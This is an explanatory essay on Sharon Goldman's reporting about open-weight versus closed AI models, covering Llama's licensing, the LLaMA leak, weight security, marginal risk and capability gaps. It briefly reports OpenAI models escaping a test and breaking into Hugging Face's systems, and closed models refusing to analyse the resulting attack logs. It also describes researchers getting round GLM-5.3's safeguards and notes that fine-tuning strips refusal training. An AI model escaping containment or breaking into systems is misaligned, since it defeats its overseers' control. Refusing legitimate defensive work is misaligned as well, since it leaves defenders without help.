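# Sharon Goldman's reporting on open and closed AI models

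## Who Sharon Goldman is and what "open" and "closed" mean

Sharon Goldman is a technology journalist who has covered artificial intelligence since 2022, first for VentureBeat, then for Fortune, and since June 2026 in her own newsletter and podcast, Ground Level AI. Several of her main stories cover the dispute over whether a company that has built a powerful AI model should let anyone download it or keep it on its own computers and sell access. Most of those stories involve Llama, the family of language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, began releasing in February 2023. Meta's main rivals, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did not offer their best models for download.

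### Goldman's beat

Goldman freelanced for CIO.com, Adweek, Business Insider and others before she covered AI full-time, according to Roush (2026), in *Fortune's Goldman departing to start new venture*. She then spent two years as a senior reporter at VentureBeat, a technology news site. At Fortune, she coauthored the magazine's AI newsletter, Eye on AI, and her author page lists more than a dozen stories from May and June 2026. She framed her new venture around the question "What happens when AI meets the real world?", according to her announcement, quoted by Roush (2026) in *Goldman launches Ground Level AI*. On The Media Copilot, a podcast about AI and the news business, she told the host, Pete Pachal, why she had turned from model releases to data centres, security, jobs and policy: "To say you're covering AI today is like boiling the ocean."

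Despite the change of subject, Goldman covered the open-model dispute again within weeks of the launch, as she mentioned in an interview for Bospar's *What One of AI's Best-Sourced Reporters Actually Reads* (2026). Bospar is a public relations firm and the piece is partly advice to its clients on how to pitch to her, so its praise is weak evidence, but the quotations are useful. Goldman reads the general and financial press for breadth and uses X because AI researchers talk there. She often looks up the people who post, since many have "very serious agendas". Asked whom she trusts outside journalism, she named Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, and Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta. Lambert had already appeared as an expert in Goldman's *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (2024), a long Fortune feature. Lambert knows the field well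 but also takes a side in it, which is relevant when Lambert dismisses a complaint about Meta's vocabulary.

### What a download hands over

A finished language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, runs them through the weights, produces the next piece of text, and repeats. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can do this without the developer's consent or an internet connection.

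The developer of a closed model never hands over that file. A customer types into the developer's app, or pays to send requests from another program through an API. The request travels to the developer's computers, where software can check it before it reaches the model and check the answer before it goes back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, which changes what the user can do afterwards.

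The most obvious benefit is privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending patient or client details to anyone. The downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Goldman's feature describes a law firm building a specialised legal model this way and owning the result. Customers of a closed model can fine-tune it only through the developer, if the developer offers that option, and within the developer's limits.

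A downloaded copy of an open model also keeps working whatever happens to the company that made it. A developer can change, reprice or withdraw a closed model, and governments can restrict access to it. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) describes how a US Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Customers who had built on them could do nothing.

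Each of these freedoms takes a control away from the developer. A company that runs its own model can filter requests for help with writing malware, for example, notice a customer who keeps trying, and close the account. It can ship such filters with an open model, but the user can leave them switched off. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users of an open model can remove this safeguard by fine-tuning the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, notes that "once released, model weights cannot be recalled", even if a danger comes to light later. The developer may still forbid misuse in the licence, but that does little against someone the developer cannot identify.

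Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm an open release makes possible beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. If a search engine or a paid chatbot would have given a criminal the same help, the marginal risk is small. But an open model can add risk even if it is weaker than the best closed one, because someone monitors how the closed one is used.

In practice the freedoms also cost money. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, put the best model that runs on a single server ten points below the top scorer on a widely used index of model ability. The best that fits on one graphics chip was 23 points below. In Mozilla's survey of developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of computing. Many people therefore rent open-weight models too. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests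 to many models, eight of the ten most used in August 2026 were open-weight. Someone who rents an open model gives up the privacy of running it themselves, but can move to another host or to their own machines if the terms get worse.

### Open weights and open source

The term "open source" comes from software and predates the debate over AI models. Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write, and a program is open source if its code is public and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, which coined the term, maintains a ten-point definition that, among other things, bars licences from discriminating against people, groups or fields of endeavour.

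An AI model does not fit this scheme neatly because its behaviour comes from its training data at least as much as from its code. Someone with only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot see its training data or rebuild it. In the strict sense, open-source AI means a model released with its code, enough information about its data, and a free licence, so that others can study, change and share it. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls releasing the weights alone "open distribution". He argues that researchers who have only the weights cannot study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, and can only observe the finished system and guess.

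Few models pass the strict test. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the account of the data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to an exception outside that list, from a Swiss public consortium that published its national model's weights, data and training code. Many arrangements fall between that and a fully closed model, and Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in a law review article that the choice between "open" and "closed" is itself a "dangerous oversimplification" carried over from software. They have a point when it comes to law-making, because a rule written for "open" models has to specify which parts of a model it means.

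Llama 2, which Meta released on July 18, 2023 to catch up with its rivals, shows that a model can be open in some parts and closed in others. Anyone could download the weights and starting code and use them commercially for free, but Meta did not disclose the training data. *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023), by another Fortune reporter, described two further limits in the licence on the day of release. Any company with more than 700 million monthly active users had to ask Meta for a special licence, and nobody could use Llama 2 to improve a competing language model.

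The count applied to the month before release, June 2023, so the clause covered companies that were already huge but not start-ups that might grow later. Robison named Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat as likely targets. Rajesh Kandaswamy, a Gartner analyst, read it as a way to stop big competitors from profiting from Meta's work, and Goldman later gave the same explanation in her own words. Small developers would hardly have noticed the threshold, but it singles out a group of users, and the second limit rules out a whole kind of use. Both are hard to reconcile with a definition that forbids such restrictions. Lambert, then at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told Robison the model was "not a fully open source system" but far more open than other recent releases of comparable quality.

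Meta continued to call it open source anyway, and Goldman covered the dispute that followed in a November 2024 feature. That October, the Open Source Initiative had accused Meta of "confusing" users and "polluting" the nomenclature. It noted that Google and Microsoft had stopped using the phrase for such models and now said "open weights". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, told Goldman the critics reminded him of people who insist that vinyl is the only true way to hear good music. He said that "no one has copyright IP ownership over these two English words" and argued that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet the strict definition.

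Clegg was largely right about the facts, and Mozilla's count two years later supports the claim that hardly any leading model qualifies. But that is a reason to use another term, and "open weights" was already available. Calling the model open source also helped Meta, because it gave a product with a restricted licence and secret data the goodwill that programmers feel towards software they can inspect completely. The Open Source Initiative has kept to its distinction, and its 2026 article *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* still lists "open-weight and Open Source AI" separately. Ordinary usage is looser. A speaker in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* expected that an audience asked what "open AI" meant would give a dozen different answers.

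Goldman's own usage varies in much the same way, even within the one feature. Near the start she writes without qualification that the first Llama "was open source". By her own later account, Meta offered that model only to researchers who applied, with no commercial licence, and it reached everyone else through a leak. Further down she adds that "Llama 2 was not entirely open", and explains the missing data and the 700 million threshold. She puts "open source" in quotation marks when she reports the critics, then writes: "Nomenclature aside, Meta is winning where it matters." The feature gives readers the facts they need to see the problem, but elsewhere it follows Meta's usage and says "open source" without qualification. Where that term describes Llama, "open-weight" would be accurate.

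### How far apart they are

The debate over whether to release weights matters more because downloadable models are capable. Several groups now measure the gap between open and closed models in time, by how long ago a closed model first did what the best open model does today.

The research group Epoch AI has published its method in the most detail. It combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not yet clearly better. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to October 2025. That is a generous standard, and the average gap rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to score higher than the model it was catching up with.

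Mozilla's September report also gives about four months, but it is only partly independent because one of its figures comes from Epoch. Mozilla calculated the other, 4.4 months, from data on the length of tasks, measured in hours of human work, that models can complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its report also covers open models' weaknesses. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading closed model, scored 89%, while the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

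Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million public models, published its fall survey, Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, on November 30. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*, the survey estimated that open models trail closed ones by two to five months and that some cost about a tenth as much to use. On December 3, the AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

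Raschka's figures also show that the gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open release of November 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The gap then grew by one day each day because no better open model came out. On the same scale, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, which fits Goldman's judgement that autumn that Llama had "mostly caught up" with its closed rivals. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore only a week closer to the most capable models of its time than Llama had been two years earlier, although both open and closed models had improved greatly in between.

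The true gap is probably longer than three or four months. Epoch notes that developers of open models seem to tune them harder to public tests, and that the models do worse on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. These rankings also leave out models that the closed labs have built but not released.

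The gap is also wider in hacking ability, the skill that worries governments most. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in August 2026, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the open model in the comparison. Later that month, Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

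## The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter to Meta

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, as it then spelled the name, and offered the weights to academics, government researchers and others it had vetted (Wladawsky-Berger, *Are Open AI Models Safe?*, 2023, citing a New York Times article). Within days somebody posted the full model on BitTorrent, a system for passing large files directly between users' computers, according to the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). Meta could not undo the leak because BitTorrent has no central copy to delete.

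People quickly put LLaMA to use. Stanford researchers built a chatbot called Alpaca from it, and other people used it to write profiles and carry on conversations on the dating app Tinder. The start-up Together ran a project called RedPajama, which rebuilt LLaMA's training data to train similar open models. Goldman, then at VentureBeat, wrote two main stories about what followed. One, in April, covered the spread of these models, and the other, in June, covered two senators who held Meta responsible for it.

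### Willison's doubts

Goldman's article "With a wave of new LLMs, open source AI is having a moment" appeared on April 10, 2023. LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Goldman's sources included Simon Willison, a programmer who co-created Django, a free toolkit for building websites. *Thoughts on AI safety in this era of increasingly powerful open source* (Willison, 2023) reprinted his part of the story the same day and added comments.

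Willison told Goldman that before LLaMA, many people thought running any useful language model took $16,000 worth of video cards and a stack of 100 processors, so they had to go through OpenAI or a similar company. Now, he said, a model could run on a laptop. It would be weaker than ChatGPT, but "maybe we don't need the cutting-edge for a lot of things".

Willison explained that remark on his blog. Programmers had begun to connect language models to tools. In the technique he had in mind, ReAct, the model outputs a request for a calculation or a search, another program carries it out, and the model continues with the result. Willison guessed that any model good enough to summarise text could work this way. If so, a laptop could run an impressive assistant without OpenAI. His guess matters to the argument about openness because, if it is right, the gap between a small open model and the best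 closed one is less important, for harmful uses as well as useful ones.

Willison noted that OpenAI had filters to stop ChatGPT from writing things like a Hitler manifesto, but with a downloaded model "you could potentially train a fascist language model", and people on the message board 4chan were already trying to make "anti-woke" ones. He also worried about romance scams, in which a swindler courts a victim online and then asks for money. These scams take many personal messages, which limits how many victims a gang can work on at once, but a language model could write the messages to all of them.

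Willison still leaned towards open models. He used language models every day, took on more ambitious projects because of them, and did not want "just a few giant companies" to control them. But he asked Goldman, "What if the risks of misuse outweigh the benefits of openness?" He went further on the blog, writing that most of the critics' arguments felt entirely correct to him. He thought laws might reduce the worst risks, but that legislators moved far more slowly than the technology. Willison had no figures on how often criminals used the models, and hardly anyone could have had any so soon after the release. His view is a judgement about who should hold power over the technology, and he admitted that the evidence might later go against him.

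### The senators' charges

On June 6, 2023, the two leaders of the Senate subcommittee, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked nine questions and wanted answers by June 15. They did not propose a law or ask Meta to withdraw LLaMA, which would have been impossible.

The senators' main complaint was that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of what would happen if the model spread. They called the leak regrettable "but predictable" because Meta had done so little to prevent it. Meta's release paper for LLaMA had measurements of bias but little else about testing or preventing abuse, whereas OpenAI had published much more about ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose weights it had not released.

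The senators also objected to how the model behaved. ChatGPT would refuse to write a note pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money to get out of trouble, but LLaMA would write it. LLaMA would also produce answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The senators wrote that a released model "will always be available to bad actors".

That last point is the strongest in the letter, since it holds for any open model and none of Goldman's experts denied it. The evidence of actual harm is much weaker. The senators cited two cases involving LLaMA, the Tinder conversations and Alpaca. They wrote that Stanford took Alpaca down because of incorrect and troubling answers, but the headline of the article they cited also gives rising costs as a reason. Their other examples came from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and from ChatGPT, which criminals had used for malware,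 phishing and fraud. The ChatGPT example helps Meta's case as much as it hurts it, because criminals could already get such help from a closed model. The senators also misstated a statistic, writing that pornographic deepfakes feature women "96% of the time", while the headline they cited gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

These weaknesses do not affect the charge that Meta failed to assess the risk, and several of the senators' questions were good. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, and whether it had considered offering access through an API or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's own computers. Meta had some interest in controlled access. VentureBeat's *Open source AI continues to celebrate as Big Tech mulls over moats* reports that Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research,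 had told the publication she hoped to find a way "to allow transparency for verifiability audits of these models". But Meta had sent approved researchers the model file itself, so a single leaked copy was enough to defeat the vetting. The senators also asked whether Meta had a policy for deciding when a model is too capable to release, a question that governments and labs were still arguing over in 2026.

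The letter also contains much of the case for openness. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote that experts "compellingly argue" that open access lets a larger community find and fix flaws, and that the full model allows research that is harder to do on closed systems. They warned that centralised AI could entrench the biggest technology companies and wanted a field that was not "dominated by a few select corporations". Willison had given Goldman the same reason for leaning towards open models.

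### The replies

Goldman's story for VentureBeat came out the same week. It opened by saying that, according to experts, the letter "sends a threat to the open-source AI community". Zuckerberg declined to comment, though he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a company meeting. All five experts Goldman quoted opposed the letter or defended the release. She gave the senators' side only by quoting the letter's charges, and left out its concessions. The story did not mention that the senators shared the experts' worry about a few companies controlling AI. In the remarks she printed, nobody answered the complaint that Meta had released LLaMA without a proper risk assessment. Her April story, with a source who argued against himself, gave a fairer picture of the question.

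Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected to the letter as pressure, calling it a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to pressure the companies that host open models or do business with their makers next, and said "that's how you get to regulating open source without formally regulating open source". The letter gives his view some support, because the senators reminded Zuckerberg that Meta was under a consent decree, a binding settlement, with the Federal Trade Commission. But legislators have to be able to ask a company what it did, and a company that had assessed the risks could have answered most of the senators' questions easily. If the senators meant to frighten Meta away from open releases, they failed, since it released Llama 2 for anyone to download six weeks later.

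Two of the experts suspected Meta's competitors. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI and creator of a popular open-source programming tool, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". He had criticised OpenAI since it launched GPT-4, when he said its technical report was "masquerading as research". His evidence was circumstantial. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified before the same subcommittee three weeks earlier and had agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. The senators held up OpenAI's documentation as an example to Meta, but they also listed crimes that people had committed with ChatGPT, which seems unlikely if they were trying to help OpenAI.

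Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Microsoft, acting through OpenAI, was "running scared", as it had been of the free operating system Linux in the late 1990s. He recalled that Steve Ballmer of Microsoft had wanted people to believe open source was evil, when it was really a competitor to Windows. The comparison is a good reason to check who gains from a warning, but it does not show that the warning is false, since a company can profit from pointing out a real danger.

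Vipul Ved Prakash, the co-founder of Together, was the only one of the five to address a specific harm. He had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, and he said "with confidence" that spammers would not use LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to write their messages. He was well qualified to judge bulk spam in 2023. But his argument depends on the price of running a model, which can fall, and it does not cover Willison's romance scams or the senators' example of a note from someone posing as a son. Those frauds work because each message is tailored to its victim, unlike cheap bulk text.

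Prakash also compared language models to programming languages, which nobody restricts even though some people use them to write malicious programs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a programming language is of little use to someone who cannot program, while a language model supplies some of the skill. His complaint that the debate had "little to zero supporting evidence of societal harms" was fairer, at least as a description of the letter.

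### Manning's argument

Christopher Manning, the director of the Stanford AI Lab, encouraged the government and the AI community to develop rules and norms for everyone who builds or uses large models, and he defended open release only "in this instance". He accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam, but he did not consider its release "an unacceptable risk" because it was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models and not dramatically bigger than the models that open-source groups had already published. He added that "often it is better to regulate uses of technology rather than the availability".

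The story compares the models partly by size. It gives the largest closed models roughly 175 to 512 billion weights, LLaMA 60 billion (Meta's own figure was 65 billion) and the open-source GPT-NeoX 20 billion. But size is a poor measure of ability. Manning also pointed, as did William Falcon, to a new open model from the Technology Innovation Institute, backed by the United Arab Emirates government, that was better than LLaMA with only 40 billion weights.

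Manning concluded from this that it "wouldn't have made much difference" to progress whether Meta released LLaMA. That was more plausible in June, when the Emirati model was available, than in February. Goldman's other sources also give reasons to doubt it. Willison credited LLaMA with changing what people thought a home computer could do, and Prakash's company had copied its training data. Manning's reasoning also has a problem in principle. If a release is acceptable whenever it is only somewhat better than the last one, a long series of releases can reach any level of danger without any one of them looking unacceptable.

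Manning's comparison depends on how far open models trail closed ones, which Epoch AI now puts at four months on average. It also depends on the fact, which he did not state, that the best closed models of 2023 were not very dangerous. If the best closed models are dangerous, the open models that trail them will be dangerous a few months later.

By autumn 2026 this had happened in hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on China, described a September report from an American developer which found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. The committee chairmen want to reduce American use of Chinese models,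 which gives them a motive to stress the threat, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. Manning may well have been right about LLaMA, but his reason does not cover the strongest open models now, because being five months behind no longer makes a model safe.

His principle about regulating uses does not depend on the gap. Fraud is a crime whether the swindler uses LLaMA, ChatGPT or no AI, and a law against it does not stop a student from downloading a model to learn from it. Enforcement is harder. *Open-Source LLMs*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, objects that with open-source technology "there is no one to hold responsible for misuse". That goes slightly too far, because the police can still prosecute users they find, but no company can notice the misuse and cut the user off. Punishing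 people afterwards is a reasonable policy for spam and most fraud but a poor one for an engineered epidemic, where the harm would be vast and irreversible. Manning said "often", which leaves room for such exceptions.

### The same question in July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the question in Washington, this time about Chinese models. Dellinger (2026) reported in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that the Trump administration had already considered barring Chinese labs from operating in the United States without a licence and making American companies responsible for the risks of hosting Chinese models. Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI, wrote that officials would not need a ban: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". Thierer had predicted much the same method three years earlier.

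The industry answered on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, which Weber had accused of being afraid of open models, organised it, and 235 companies signed, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI joined over the weekend, days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described it warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The signatories conceded that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They had a recent example from that month, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that closed models then refused to analyse the attack logs, and Hugging Face used open models instead.

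Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a July 27 post for Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals and would mainly protect companies like his from competition. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also doubted that open models favour defenders, because in biology an attacker might soon make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years. Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that failed its test. If the government blocked its release, it would be banning that model, though not open weights in general.

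The government did not impose a ban or adopt Amodei's tests. The vetting framework it showed companies on August 4 was voluntary and exempted open-weight models, according to three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that officials might still review an open model later if its abilities improved sharply. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. In November, however, the government tightened Chinese labs' access to chips and to American models, in line with two of Amodei's proposals, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

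In Congress, the concern had largely shifted from whether a model was open to where it came from. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that on November 20 the chairmen of the two House committees called for an American open-weight programme and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work. The administration was then considering a milder step, requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, to discourage the practice without forbidding it, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

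## Why Anthropic and OpenAI guard their model weights

In December 2023, six months after two senators criticized Meta for losing control of a model file, Goldman wrote a story for VentureBeat about companies determined to protect theirs. It begins with Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models. Anthropic had about 300 employees then, and Clinton's small team handled everything from data to physical security. But he told Goldman that he spent "almost half" of his time on "protecting that one file", the terabyte or so of numbers that make up Claude's weights.

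Any company would protect such a file for commercial reasons, since a thief would get the product of very expensive training for almost nothing. Clinton knew that people assumed this was the motive, but he said Anthropic worried much more about the technology reaching criminals, terrorists or hostile states, because anyone who took the whole file would have "the entire neural network". Both motives call for the same security measures, so Clinton's work cannot show which one matters more. The difference is important for open models. If Anthropic were only protecting its property, Meta would have no reason to keep Llama to itself on that account, but any developer's weights could endanger the public.

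OpenAI had a similar policy. In October 2023 it said that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models beyond itself and its partner Microsoft, and that outsiders could use its most capable models through an API. That month President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the US government who held the weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

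### Theft and release

Goldman's story draws on *Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights*, a new report from the policy think tank RAND. Its authors included Sella Nevo, the director of a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technologies, and the AI researcher Dan Lahav. The report describes about 40 distinct ways to steal weights and gives evidence that attackers already used such methods. Nevo was not worried about the models of 2023, but he thought it "eminently plausible that within two years" models would matter a great deal to national security, for example because someone might use them to develop biological weapons. He also thought the companies were "not on track" to protect their weights from the attackers who would want them by then.

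Goldman then turns to open models, writing that experts disagree about the risk of leaked weights, "especially when it comes to open source AI". This combines the question of whether a company can keep its weights private with the question of whether it should. The answers can differ, as with Meta, which gave away Llama 2 but also promised to secure its unreleased frontier weights and limit access to staff who needed them for their jobs.

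A thief would probably use stolen weights in secret, giving attackers a tool that defenders didn't get, whereas an open release gives the weights to everyone, including security researchers. None of the people Goldman quoted in defence of openness suggested that Anthropic should be careless with Claude.

The case for keeping weights closed depends partly on how secure they are. A developer can filter requests and close accounts only while customers must go through it to use the model. If a foreign intelligence service could have copied Claude in 2023, Anthropic's controls held back ordinary criminals and honest researchers but not the most capable attackers. Outsiders cannot easily check Nevo's warning about this, because a successful thief has good reason to keep the theft secret.

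### The marginal-risk test

Goldman contrasted RAND's concern with a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, by Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others, argued that open models counter market concentration, speed up innovation and make AI more transparent. The "critical question", according to the brief, was marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add compared with closed models or older technology, and the evidence for it "remains quite limited".

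To see how the test works, suppose 100 swindlers want a computer to write their letters, and 60 of them manage it with search engines and paid chatbots. A company then releases an open model, and the number rises to 65. All 65 may switch to the open model because it is free, and a newspaper could truthfully report that 65 swindlers use it. But the model's marginal risk is only the five additional swindlers, because the other 60 would have had their letters anyway.

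Now suppose the chatbot companies improve their filters, so that only 20 swindlers would succeed without the open model. The open model hasn't changed, but its marginal risk is now 45. Marginal risk therefore depends on how well closed models resist misuse, and a release that added little harm in one year may add a lot in another.

The Stanford researchers and Nevo mostly address different questions, since the brief is about the evidence available in 2023 and Nevo was making a forecast about 2025. They hardly disagreed about the models of the day. Clinton, who wanted governments to regulate frontier models first, also told Goldman that current open-source models "do not pose the biggest risks that we're concerned about". The Stanford researchers and Nevo do disagree about how much evidence a government should wait for. Nevo's position is stronger in one respect, because a developer can withdraw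 a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't undo an open release.

### Who benefits from inspection, and whether it is too late

Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, told Goldman that "security usually comes from being open". He was applying a well-established rule of software that a program protected only by secrecy is not very safe, while public code lets anyone look for faults. The rule only partly applies to AI models. A programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so outsiders mostly have to test the model.

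Heather Frase, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, answered Patry more directly. She agreed that a large community had kept open-source software stable and secure. But a fault in an operating system mostly hurt the people who had installed it. With open weights, she said, the likely victims are "not the users but people intentionally targeted for harm", such as someone whose identity a swindler steals with a deepfake. Users want the faults that hurt them fixed, but a swindler has no reason to report a model that writes good scam letters, so Patry's rule doesn't protect the swindler's victims.

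The best later evidence for Patry's side concerns access to a capable tool. Hugging Face had to investigate a July 2026 break-in with open models because closed ones refused to help. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats this as a clear example of open models making defence easier. It is a good example, though a closed developer could also solve that problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model.

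William Falcon of Lightning AI, who had also defended the LLaMA release, told Goldman that worrying about leaks was "too late". People knew how to train models, he said, and the weights were already out and "cannot be stopped". He was right about the models people had already downloaded. That week the French start-up Mistral had released its newest model by posting a torrent link. But his argument does not apply to Clinton, who was guarding a model that nobody outside the company had.

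Falcon's remark that open developers were "catching up very quickly" is more serious, because it implies that guarding the weights only delays others from getting similar capabilities. That delay can still be valuable if somebody uses it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

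Competitors may also be able to copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. Researchers at Graphistry, a company that tested the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported the suspicion without confirming it, and the developer, Z.ai, did not reply to a request for comment. If Graphistry is right, guarding the weights does not stop competitors from copying a model through the service its developer sells.

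### The forecasts and GLM-5.3

The two years in Nevo's prediction ended in December 2025. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had used Claude through Anthropic's own service rather than stealing its weights. *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025), a post on Schneier's security blog, reprinted part of the announcement, which some readers there dismissed as marketing. Seven months later the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Nevo was right that the technology would matter to governments and roughly right about when, although hacking became the pressing concern before biology did.

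Clinton had also predicted that within a year or two companies would go from fixing their software on "Patch Tuesday", Microsoft's monthly date for security updates, to "doing patches every day". His timing was too early, but he was right that patching would become more frequent. By October 2026, so many critical flaws were coming to light that people began to call the month "Black October".

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai trained specifically to find security flaws and released in August 2026, is the hardest test of the Stanford brief's position. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's ability to find flaws, and first let selected security partners use it under controlled conditions. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model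 finds known vulnerabilities. That was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The House committees based their comparison with Mythos Preview on Anthropic's September 29 analysis. Fasano and colleagues also tried to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, but never on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. They concluded that the "lax safeguards" significantly increased the abilities available to malicious users, and that the model could also help defenders.

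This is the second case in the example above, where closed models have become harder to misuse and an open one adds more risk. But Anthropic's emphasis on lax safeguards is a little misleading, because users can remove the safeguards from any model they download. Stricter ones would have stopped casual misuse but only delayed a determined attacker. Most of the added risk comes from releasing such a capable model at all. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, and Axios noted in July that closed labs stand to gain from scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who think such scrutiny could lead to rules that entrench the largest companies.

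Tests by Irregular, an AI security firm, suggest that the model's capabilities are more modest. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the model never completed the other ten. Completing a scenario once doesn't show that the model can do so reliably, although an attacker who can try again cheaply may need only one success.

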